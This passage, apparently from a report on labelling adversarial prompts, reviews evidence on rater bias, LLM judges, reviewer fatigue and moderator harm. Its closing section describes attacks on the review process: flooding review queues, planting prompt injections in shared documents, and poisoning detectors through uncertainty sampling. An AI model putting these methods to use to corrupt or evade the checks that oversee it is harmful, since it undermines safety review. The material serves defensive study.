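A second study was closer to ordinary labelling work: 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. It found the same main patterns for prejudiced posts, though they were weaker. Conservative raters also found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist.

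These biases can carry over into detectors. Sap and colleagues compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On prejudiced posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The raters gave their own opinions, so the effects would probably be smaller among reviewers applying a detailed policy. Detailed guidelines produced much higher agreement in the hate speech experiment described earlier, but they may not remove the bias. Sap and colleagues point to datasets whose annotators had detailed definitions and still labelled African American English as toxic too often.

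Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, tested whether raters' backgrounds affected their judgements in a larger set of DICES data, in which 252 people in the United States and India rated 1,340 conversations. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they got back. Black raters were more likely to call this unsafe (70%) than white raters (36%).

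Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone once the analysis controlled for other factors, but some combinations did. For example, the odds of giving a less safe rating were roughly half as high for East Asian women as for white men. The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but its text and a figure caption contradict each other on whether older raters were stricter or more lenient.

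The findings about combinations of factors need caution. Allowing race to interact with the other factors raised the share of variation explained only from 28.1% to 29.7%. Some groups were also small, with 10 Indigenous and 11 multiracial raters, so a few unusual individuals could produce an apparent group difference.

Neither study covered adversarial intent, but similar effects could plausibly arise when reviewers judge it. For instance, a reviewer might read an unfamiliar dialect, a non-native speaker's bluntness or a hacker's slang as hostile. If so, hiring one person from each demographic group would be a weak remedy, because people within a group differ so much.

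### Choosing a jury

Under majority voting, the make-up of the labelling workforce determines whose view prevails, often without anyone having chosen that make-up. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes making the choice openly. Its system is trained on a dataset that records who gave each label, so it can predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. The operator specifies the make-up of a 12-person jury by characteristics such as gender, race or politics. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and takes the median result.

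It can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 4 and a comment counts as toxic if the jury's average is above 1. Seven jurors are from a group with a predicted rating of 0.5 and five are from a group with a predicted rating of 1.5, for an average of 0.92. Replacing one juror from the first group with one from the second raises the average to exactly 1, which isn't enough. Replacing two raises it to 1.08, so the operator learns that changing two jurors would reverse the verdict.

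Gordon and colleagues tested jury learning on toxic comments. A standard detector's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by an average of 0.90 points. Adding information about each annotator's demographic group reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about the individual reduced it to 0.61, so more than two-thirds of the improvement came from the individual information. The standard detector was also less accurate for Black annotators (an error of 1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), and jury learning almost closed that gap.

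They then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and 16 gave usable results. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times their share in the original dataset, where white annotators did 74% of the labelling. Most moderators deliberately added people from groups that the sample comments attacked. These juries changed 14% of the detector's decisions. Nobody can say whether those decisions improved, because the method assumes there is no neutral standard to check them against.

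The people most affected by errors in labelling adversarial prompts include security testers, whose legitimate requests get flagged, and fraud victims, who are harmed when malicious requests are missed. A jury of four testers, four fraud investigators and four ordinary users might split by profession on the phishing request. The company could then see that professional experience was driving the disagreement, but the votes couldn't settle the factual question of whether this sender had a contract to test the bank's staff.

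### The case for a single standard

Companies have good reasons to distrust this approach. Security rules have to be enforceable, and two users who send the same prompt in the same circumstances should get the same treatment. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CoPE* that companies generally write the rules for frontline reviewers as "black and white codes" that leave as little as possible to personal judgment. Otherwise reviewers, and the detectors trained on their decisions, would be unpredictable. Specialist teams can use discretion on difficult cases, but they are too slow to handle more than a tiny fraction.

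Gordon and colleagues reply that every detector already favours some people's judgment. Where people disagree about what counts as harassment, for example, any decision will match some views and not others, and a majority vote only hides the choice of whose views to follow. A company can also use a jury and still apply a single standard, by fixing the jury's composition and using it for every case.

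The objection is strong against letting each reviewer apply a personal standard, but much weaker against openly choosing whose judgment sets the common standard. A practical difficulty remains, because users can read a rule before they type a prompt but can't easily predict a jury's verdict. For decisions about accounts, a company could use juries to find where people disagree about a draft rule, then settle those points in writing.

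### AI models in place of people

Many companies now give much of this labelling to AI models, which are far cheaper than people. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with professional reviewers on 1,500 social media videos. The researchers work for Zefr, a brand safety company, which helps keep advertisements away from unsuitable videos. The task was to identify videos with drugs, alcohol or tobacco, videos with death, injury or war, and videos for children.

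The human reviewers had an F1 of 0.98 and cost $974, or about 65 cents per video. The two best models, both versions of Google's Gemini 2.0, scored 0.91 and cost $28 and $56, or 2 to 4 cents per video. The models are now several generations old, so the gap in accuracy may well have narrowed.

F1 combines missed videos and wrong flags into one score, so it doesn't show which kind of mistake the models made. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 98% of the unsuitable videos, about the same as the human reviewers, but only 84% of its flags were correct, compared with 98% of the reviewers' flags. These figures imply that the model wrongly flagged about 23% of suitable videos, while the reviewers wrongly flagged about 2.4%. More than half of the test videos were unsuitable. If only 1% were unsuitable, then at the same error rates about 4% of the model's flags would be correct, compared with 29% of the reviewers'.

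Some of the mistakes came from individual words. Two models classified a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer" as being about drugs, and all six did the same with a Japanese video about caffeine addiction. The models generally did worse on videos that weren't in English. The human reviewer misclassified a video featuring Dexter, a fictional serial killer, which the models got right because they recognised the character.

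The models in this test answered simple questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, which are much easier than questions about intent. Newer systems apply a whole written policy to a piece of text, so a company can change its rules without training a new detector. OpenAI released two of these, called gpt-oss-safeguard, for anyone to download. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which models applied several policies to each text at once. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 and 52.2% for a model OpenAI uses internally.

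These scores understate how accurate the models are on each policy, because one mistake on any policy fails the whole text. With five policies, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get about 47% of texts fully right if its mistakes were independent. OpenAI acknowledges that a detector trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than a model reasoning from the policy alone.

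Gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, which could help a reviewer check a decision. But the reasoning can include invented content and can refer to rules that aren't in the policy the model was given, so a reviewer has to compare the reasoning with the policy.

Chakrabarti and colleagues built a much smaller model, CoPE, which labels a text in less than a fifth of a second. They trained it on examples with contradictory labels under different policies, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising a single policy. They report that it equals or beats leading models about 100 times its size in seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. The seven don't include jailbreaks or adversarial intent. Its designers also aimed for unambiguous training data, so its performance on borderline prompts could be quite different.

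An AI model doesn't get tired and can apply the same wording to every case, but it is less consistent when the system changes. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research in which small changes to a prompt altered the labels, and other research in which equally accurate detectors disagreed about the same content because of details such as the random seed used in training.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

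Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, shows how large this sensitivity can be. He asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to judge 10,054 prompts. Some contained indirect injections, which are prompt injections hidden in material such as emails, and the rest were benign. He varied only the model's instructions. The last column of the table applies his results to the earlier example of a million prompts a day, assuming that the 1,000 malicious ones are all indirect injections.

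| Instructions to the judge | Injections caught | Benign prompts flagged | Human reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request to classify | 11.0% | 1.4% | 70 |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 26 |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 177 |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 949 |

Some of this is a trade-off between catching attacks and sparing benign prompts, as when an operator moves a threshold. The "security analyst" wording mostly made the model flag more inputs, including 91% of the benign emails in one dataset. But with wording that mentioned indirect injection, the model caught more attacks and wrongly flagged fewer benign prompts, perhaps because the basic wording didn't specify what to look for. In a broader test with basic instructions, the same model caught 86% of openly harmful requests but only 7% of indirect injections.

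Fomin also asked the model to reason step by step, but it never produced a usable verdict on adversarial prompts. Larger and newer models are probably less fragile, though these tests didn't include any.

People are sensitive to instructions too, but a team will interpret a badly worded instruction in different ways, and some members may ask what it means. A model applies one interpretation to every prompt, so a single edit to its instructions can change a million labels at once. A company should therefore test new wording on a fixed set of prompts before using it, and record which version of the instructions produced each label.

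### Testing an AI against disputed labels

Such a test needs correct answers, and for borderline prompts these are usually human labels. This makes the test circular, because a model that disagrees with the labels loses marks even when it is right.

Suppose human labels are correct for 85% of borderline prompts. A perfect model would match them 85% of the time. A model that was right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the human ones, would match them only 78% of the time. A third model that had learned the annotators' habits, including their prejudices, might match their labels 95% of the time while being right no more often than the annotators. Choosing the model that agreed most with the human labels would therefore select the least accurate of the three.

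The human score of 0.98 in the brand-safety study measures how often a senior colleague agreed with the reviewers on a sample of their work. If the colleague and the reviewers shared a misconception, the resulting errors would be counted as correct, and a model that didn't share it would be marked wrong for disagreeing.

It helps a little to compare how often a model agrees with a person with how often two people agree with each other. *Paved with True Intents* used an AI judge to decide whether a model's description of a user's intent was faithful to a human-written one. On 100 examples, the judge agreed with an expert 74% of the time (kappa 0.48), while a second person agreed with the expert 80% of the time (kappa 0.60). With so few examples, the six-point gap could easily be chance. Even a model that matched the human agreement rate might only be making the same mistakes as people.

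Constructed attacks avoid part of the problem, because the researchers know where they put the injections. But they can also let a detector score well just by recognising a dataset's style. This was possible in Fomin's main comparison, where 11 of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign. Detectors trained on a model's internal signals had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from datasets they had trained on, but 0.912 when Fomin left each test dataset out of training.

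A better check for borderline prompts is a blind second review of the cases where the model's label differs from the human's, as in the security benchmark described earlier. A reviewer who also has the account's history would make the check more independent. Some of the cases where the labels match need checking too.

### Who writes the policy

The written policy often determines the label, whether the labeller is a person or a model. One company's policy might classify any request for an email that imitates a real bank as malicious, while another's might allow such requests for staff training if the email contains no working link. Careful labellers at the two companies could then give opposite labels to the same phishing request, and each would be correct under their own policy. Better training, more reviewers or a stronger model would make each company's labels more consistent but would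 not resolve the disagreement between them.

Policies reflect their owners' aims. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that a for-profit platform might focus on content that upsets advertisers, while a community platform might care more about whether members feel welcome. Some services set all their rules centrally, while others, such as Reddit, let users set some of them. An AI company may similarly define misuse broadly if it mainly fears a scandal, and narrowly if many of its customers work in security.

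When a model applies a written policy, whoever wrote the policy has more power, because hundreds of reviewers are no longer there to question a rule or quietly interpret it sensibly. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) tells developers to supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds. This lets a small company set rules that suit its users, but two services running the same model can then use different definitions of an attack.

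The people a policy affects seldom help to write it. Security testers and novelists usually learn what it prohibits when a model refuses their request or a company closes their account. A company could show them a draft policy with 50 labelled borderline prompts and ask which labels they would dispute. The company would still make the final decision, but it would know which people each rule was likely to disadvantage, and could publish its reasons along with the policy.

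## Fatigue, rare cases and harm to reviewers

A reviewer who understands a policy perfectly can still misapply it to the 150th prompt of the day. Such mistakes are usually attributed to fatigue, a word that covers several different problems. People's attention drifts when they watch for something for a long time, they overlook rare cases even when rested, they accept a machine's suggestions without checking them, and some of the material can make them ill. Shorter shifts may reduce the first problem but leave the others unchanged.

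### Attention over time

In the Second World War, radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, as *Workload Transition* recounts. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved around a blank dial one step per second, except for 12 double steps every half-hour. Volunteers watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double step. They missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last.

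Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think concentrating on a dull task uses up mental resources faster than they recover, while others think people's minds wander because the task gives them too little to do.

A prompt stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, whereas a double jump in the clock test was over in a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between cancer screening and vigilance experiments. Reviewers whose minds wander can reread the prompt, but only if they notice the lapse, and someone skimming a long prompt may never realize that they skipped a crucial sentence.

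The most direct evidence on labelling text comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 0.60 in the seventh. Under the version of kappa used in this study, two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the seventh.

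The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often in later batches, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as a sign that at least two of the three were working on autopilot. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, whereas it would be about 1.6 if the dataset's labels came in random order. This part of the evidence is weak because a change in the mix of tweets could have produced the same increase.

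Working speed didn't explain the decline either. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but mostly before agreement fell. The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Later batches coincided with tests and deadlines at the university, and the students spread the work over more days.

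That could mean that each student's standards shifted from day to day, or that students who worked at the same time sat together and talked, although the study called for independent work. The study had three annotators and no second group on a different timetable, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers who want to model tired annotators have little other evidence to use, and the simulations in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) assume that fatigue worsens performance by 2% or 4%.

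### Decision fatigue in court

Decision fatigue is the separate idea that making many decisions in a row pushes people towards whichever choice takes the least effort. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the best-known evidence for it, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on requests from prisoners, mostly for parole. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two meal breaks. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on refusing requests, which leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged.

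Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases wasn't random. Their reply, quoted in Collins's *The “effect is too large” heuristic*, drew on interviews with lawyers, a parole judge and officials. They reported that prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, usually went last in a session, and that the board tried to finish one prison's cases before a break. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained when they controlled for whether prisoners had lawyers.

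*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) used simulations to show that the share of favourable rulings can fall during a session even if the cases come in random order and the judge never tires. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge who wants lunch may avoid starting a case that looks long, which would postpone more of the favourable cases. With five minutes left in a simulated session, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases were favourable, only about 13% of the cases that still fit would be favourable. The simulated decline was about as steep as the real one.

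This explanation requires judges to guess how long the next case will take. When Glöckner assumed they could not, he found a much smaller drop of about 15%, and only when he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had done. He also doubted that mental exhaustion could have such a large effect, because a replication by 23 laboratories had found an effect close to zero.

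Newer data from the same setting supports a weaker version of the original result. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, analysed 804 parole decisions from 2005 to 2008 and found a fall from about 60% to 30%. The team, which included two of the original researchers, kept the last cases of each session, controlled for lawyers in several ways, and found little sign that judges' planning was the main cause. Officials told them that the prison service set the order randomly, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier interviews. The decline was probably real, but it was much smaller than the famous one, and nobody has shown that tiredness caused it.

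Evidence of decision fatigue in other jobs is mixed. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* argues that it affected bank credit officers, whose software gave them cases in effectively random order. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, did not find it in medical judgements at a national telephone advice service.

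It's unclear whether decision fatigue would make prompt reviewers more lenient or stricter. Tired reviewers would let more attackers through if the easiest choice is to close the case without action, but they would punish more innocent users if the easiest choice is to confirm the machine's flag. A company could find out from its logs by comparing decisions made soon after a break with later ones, provided that its software assigns cases at random and reviewers can't postpone the long ones.

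### Missing what rarely appears

A rested person also misses a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%.

When targets are rare, people learn that "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, so they stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they say yes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that some people also get so used to answering "absent" that they press the key before they have finished looking, and that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to the effect too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and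 colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 people, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

These experiments used pictures, but there is some evidence that the effect extends to messages. In *Hacking the Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people doing an email task were worse at spotting malicious emails when these made up 1% of the total than when they made up 20%.

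Reviewers who rarely see attacks may also become too harsh on ambiguous prompts. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), people decided whether research proposals were ethical enough to go ahead. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject ambiguous ones they would have accepted before. A reviewer working through a queue with few attacks might therefore overlook one hidden in a long prompt, and also judge the phishing request too harshly because it is the worst thing they have seen all day. I expect the second mistake to matter more for borderline prompts, because the difficulty is usually in interpreting the words rather than finding them.

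The detector makes attacks less rare for reviewers. In the earlier example, attacks made up 0.1% of traffic but about 9% of the queue. However, a queue with many attacks can still contain very few of any one kind. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people who looked for several targets at once in the laboratory also did better on each target the more common it was. Reviewers who see fraud every hour but a biological weapons question only twice a year may therefore be less reliable on biological weapons.

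At 9% precision, most flags are false alarms, so a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 91% of the time. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, where analysts check alarms about possible intrusions. Analysts said that checking alarms was tedious and could lead to burnout and eventually make them insensitive to alarms.

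The interviews also showed that most of the analysts' "false positives" were alarms that had correctly detected something suspicious, but the activity had a legitimate explanation within the organisation. A penetration tester's exploit question is the same kind of case, and a better detector of exploit questions would still flag it. Alahmadi and colleagues collected analysts' opinions, so they can't say how many real intrusions the analysts missed because of alarm fatigue. Attackers can also cause this fatigue deliberately.

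### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Reviewers usually know that a machine has already judged the prompt. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two errors people can make when they rely on machines. Complacency is failing to monitor a machine that usually works, and automation bias is following its advice against other evidence. In a review queue, complacency might mean overlooking an attack because the detector scored it low, and automation bias might mean banning a novelist because the detector scored the novelist's prompt high.

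One of the main experiments in the review, from 1993, used a flight simulation. Participants steered, managed fuel and monitored an automatic system that watched the engines. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it varied. When watching the engines was their only job, people noticed nearly all the failures even with constant reliability. This suggests that the participants with several tasks had moved their attention to the ones that seemed to need it more. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are vulnerable too, and that training and instructions don't reliably prevent either problem.

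Prompt reviewers have one task at a time, but the pace may have a similar effect, because a reviewer with little time per case has a strong incentive to trust a score. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a figure of 600 to 800 items a day for moderators on social platforms, or 36 to 48 seconds each over eight hours.

Radiology is a closer comparison than flying. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%.

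Reviewers of borderline prompts could plausibly rely on the machine even more than people reading mammograms do, because a mammogram contains physical evidence that can contradict a wrong suggestion, while a borderline prompt may contain nothing that contradicts a wrong score. The damage would be hard to see in a company's statistics. If two reviewers both see a score of 0.9 and defer to it, their agreement goes up, and so does the detector's apparent accuracy. The next detector is then trained on labels that are recorded as human judgments but repeat the previous detector's scores.

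### Harm from the material

Much of what a prompt reviewer reads is harmless or dull, such as phishing emails and exploit questions. Other prompts describe child abuse, torture or suicide. Secondary trauma is the clinical term for symptoms, such as intrusive images and avoidance, that people develop from exposure to other people's suffering. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder. This shows that a clinician has linked the disorder to moderation work, but one case can't show how often it happens.

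*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* describes a survey of moderators in which 29% of respondents reported daily exposure to content they found distressing and another 21% reported weekly exposure. Those with daily exposure had higher scores for psychological distress and secondary trauma, but not significantly lower wellbeing.

Daily exposure was associated with a distress score 4.5 points higher than weekly or monthly exposure, and 4.7 points higher than even less frequent exposure. The two less exposed groups therefore differed by only about 0.2 points. The survey describes this as a dose–response effect, meaning that more exposure goes with more harm, but the numbers look more like a single step between daily exposure and anything less.

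These figures also don't establish that the material caused the distress. The question was about content that moderators *found* distressing, and a person who is already anxious or depressed may find more things distressing. Without a comparison group, a survey can't separate the effects of the content from those of low pay, night shifts and insecure contracts. If 30% of moderators had serious symptoms and 20% of call-centre workers on similar terms did too, the part specific to moderation would be 10 percentage points at most, and less if anxious people were more likely to take the job. Surveys of current staff miss people who left because they couldn't bear the work, which would make the harm look smaller.

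Following the same people over time helps to establish the order of events. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* tracked moderators in a resilience programme for 18 months. But moderators who are doing badly may leave before the final questionnaire, which can improve the average even if nobody has got better.

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, describes the best-known case involving an AI company. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm, whose staff in Kenya labelled them as examples of sexual abuse, hate speech or violence. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector of toxic text that became part of ChatGPT. The workers, about three dozen people, took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. Under its contracts, OpenAI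 paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered costs such as infrastructure, benefits and team leaders.

Three workers said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which allows two to four minutes for each. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long and would take about four minutes just to read. Sama said the target was 70 passages. All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading about a child and an animal. They said counselling was rare and unhelpful because of pressure to be productive. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, and OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse material without penalty.

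Payslips and contracts support much of the account of pay. The account of psychological harm relies on four anonymous people out of about 36, so it can't show how common such harm was. It does show how a formal safeguard can fail when a worker has to miss a target to use it. Sama ended the contracts eight months early. Most workers moved to other projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for working with explicit content, and some lost their jobs.

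One worker there, labelling a story in which a character's consent was unclear, asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The records Perrigo saw contain no answer. Annotators have to reread difficult cases like this one, so they may be exposed longest to the passages that are hardest to judge.

People who attack AI models for a living, to find weaknesses before others do, have an additional burden. *When Testing AI Tests Us* points out that they have to invent ways to get disturbing content out of a model, document the output and repeat the process. Reviewers who rewrite jailbreaks to create new training examples would have much the same burden.

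### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest didn't show the usual decline. For reading text, the case for shorter shifts is weaker, because the Setswana study could not separate tiredness from scheduling. Breaks are still worth providing for the reviewers' sake. Rotating people away from the worst material should also help if daily exposure causes the harm, though more people will then see some of it.

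Shorter shifts won't make rare attacks easier to notice. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the rare-target effect, including pairing people up and forcing them to slow down. The only one that increased detection gave people bursts of trials with many targets, told them after each trial whether they were right, and then returned them to the normal mix. Afterwards, they found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

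A higher false positive rate is a serious drawback in a queue that leads to bans. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are malicious, and the bursts raise the number of attackers caught from 70 to 80 but also raise the false positive rate from 2% to 4%. The company would catch ten more attackers and wrongly act against 198 more innocent people. The method is better suited to a first reading that only decides which cases need a closer look.

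Companies can also measure how many attacks reviewers miss by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. But each planted attack makes attacks more common, which changes the miss rate the company is trying to measure. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 real cases a day, two of them attacks. Estimating a miss rate of about 30% to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 planted attacks, which is about as many real attacks as the reviewer would see in 160 days.

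| Planted attacks per day | Share of cases that are attacks | Working days to measure one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 320 |
| 5 | 3.4% | 64 |
| 20 | 10% | 16 |

If the company plants 20 attacks a day, it can measure the reviewer's miss rate in about three weeks. But the planting raises the share of attacks in the queue to ten times its original level, and the reviewer would probably miss a larger share of them once it stopped. A team of 55 can avoid most of this problem by planting one attack per person per day and measuring the team's average miss rate, which takes six days.

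Planting cases is less convincing as a cure for the rare-target effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concludes that planting didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. Planted cases also need answers that the company is sure of, so they mostly test reviewers on clear attacks. A reviewer could spot every planted case and still have to guess about an ambiguous one like the phishing request.

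The evidence is more encouraging for hiding the machine's score until the reviewer has decided. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice, including one in which they decided first and saw the advice afterwards. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although people liked them less. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, which is very different from judging intent, but hiding a score takes almost no effort.

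Reviewers who can't see the score still know that a machine flagged the prompt. To remove that clue, a company has to mix in prompts that no detector flagged, which makes attacks rarer. Adding only a few makes little difference. In the example, one unflagged prompt for every four flagged ones would lower the share of attacks from about 9% to 7%. The unflagged prompts could also reveal attacks that the detector missed.

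Some companies show disturbing images in greyscale or blur them to protect reviewers. Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested both methods with reviewers doing their normal work. Greyscale reduced the emotional impact, while full blurring made the job difficult. Neither method helps with text. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested rewriting hateful comments in milder words and hiding whom they target, with the original available on request. In a simulated moderation task with 80 participants, this didn't reduce accuracy, but participants' mood and fatigue were no better than in the control group. Softening the words would be riskier when judging intent, because a threatening tone or an odd choice of word may be the evidence.

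If two people read each case and each independently misses 30% of attacks, only 9% of attacks get past both. But if each wrongly flags 5% of benign prompts, acting whenever either objects would raise the false positive rate to nearly 10%. The readers also have to work separately. Having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed for rare targets, and a second reader who sees the first reader's verdict may defer to it as readily as to a machine's.

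Reading everything twice roughly doubles the work, so a company has to choose which cases get a second reader. *Venire* (2024) describes a system for volunteer moderators that uses a model to predict which cases they would disagree about and sends those to a panel. This should make decisions on borderline prompts more consistent. It would help less with rare attacks, because an attack that nearly everyone overlooks produces little disagreement to predict.

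## How attackers can influence reviewers and their labels

The people who send prompts supply the material that reviewers judge, and some of them have reasons to influence the result. An attacker might want to use up reviewers' time, get harmful prompts labelled benign, get innocent users penalised, or skew the detector that the company later trains on the labels.

### Four aims

Using up reviewers' time requires the least knowledge. The attacker needs only a rough idea of what gets flagged and enough accounts to send prompts in bulk. In the earlier example, 55 reviewers could just keep up with 10,940 flagged prompts a day. Suppose an attacker adds 5,000 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts a day. If the reviewers take cases in random order, they get through 69% of the queue and leave nearly 300 of the 950 real attacks unread. Google warns Gmail users about a similar attack, mailbombing,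 which can stop them from finding legitimate emails.

Those 5,000 prompts make up about 0.5% of traffic, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain about ten of them. If annotators instead labelled the 2,000 prompts with the least certain scores, nearly all of them could be the attacker's.

To get a harmful prompt labelled benign, an attacker has to control what the reviewer sees and know roughly what the reviewer will accept. The fraudster who mentions staff training is trying to do this. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) points out that the person doing the labelling may be an insider, so an attacker could also control a reviewer. Either way, the prompt has to reach a reviewer first. If annotators label one random prompt in 500, an attacker has to send about 500 to get one labelled, but a single prompt scoring near 0.5 may be enough under uncertainty sampling.

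To get an innocent user penalised, an attacker must know who the target is and be able to put something on their record, such as a false complaint or planted text. For example, a prompt injection in a shared document can leave attack-like wording in the conversation of someone who only asked for a summary. That wording may raise the conversation's score enough to send it to a reviewer, but it wouldn't change the chance that the conversation is picked in a random sample. False complaints are probably less of a threat on a chat service than on a social network, because strangers can't see most conversations.

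To shift the next detector, an attacker must get enough examples into its training data and know something about how the company builds that data. Examples near the detector's decision boundary tend to shift it most, and uncertainty sampling is more likely to select them for labelling. Weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection limits the damage, because the attacker's prompts then count only for their share of traffic, however many of them annotators label. A company loses some of this protection if it overrepresents suspicious prompts to teach its detector about rare attacks.

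### Experiments on active learning

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014) that security systems need active learning more than most systems do, because attackers keep changing their methods and old labels go out of date. They also warned that active learning introduces new weaknesses. Some of these researchers later built the malware detector described above.

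*Adversarial Learning*, a 2017 paper by a different group (Miller, Hu and colleagues), described and criticised the 2014 simulation. The simulation's examples were points on a plane, and the system used uncertainty sampling to choose which ones to label. In each round, the attacker added a point near the detector's current boundary, chosen to reduce accuracy as much as possible once labelled. The detector got worse, but the attacker implausibly knew the boundary after every round and the true distribution of the data, which even an insider wouldn't know. The attack also seemed to depend on the labeller getting the planted points wrong.

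David Miller and colleagues repeated the simulation with a labeller who applied the best possible rule every time. The attack still reduced accuracy for about the first 15 labels, but then the detector recovered. On a more complex task, telling handwritten 5s from 6s, the attack delayed learning for much longer. Uncertainty sampling, which always picks the example the detector is least certain about, was the best strategy without an attacker and the worst with one. Mixing it with a second rule, which picks the example expected to improve the detector most, was the most reliable approach.

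Later experiments with image classifiers showed larger effects. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021), researchers added 500 hostile images to a much larger pool of normal ones and let the system choose 500 images to be labelled. It chose all 500 hostile images, whereas random selection would have picked about 63 of them. Accuracy fell by up to 50 percentage points.

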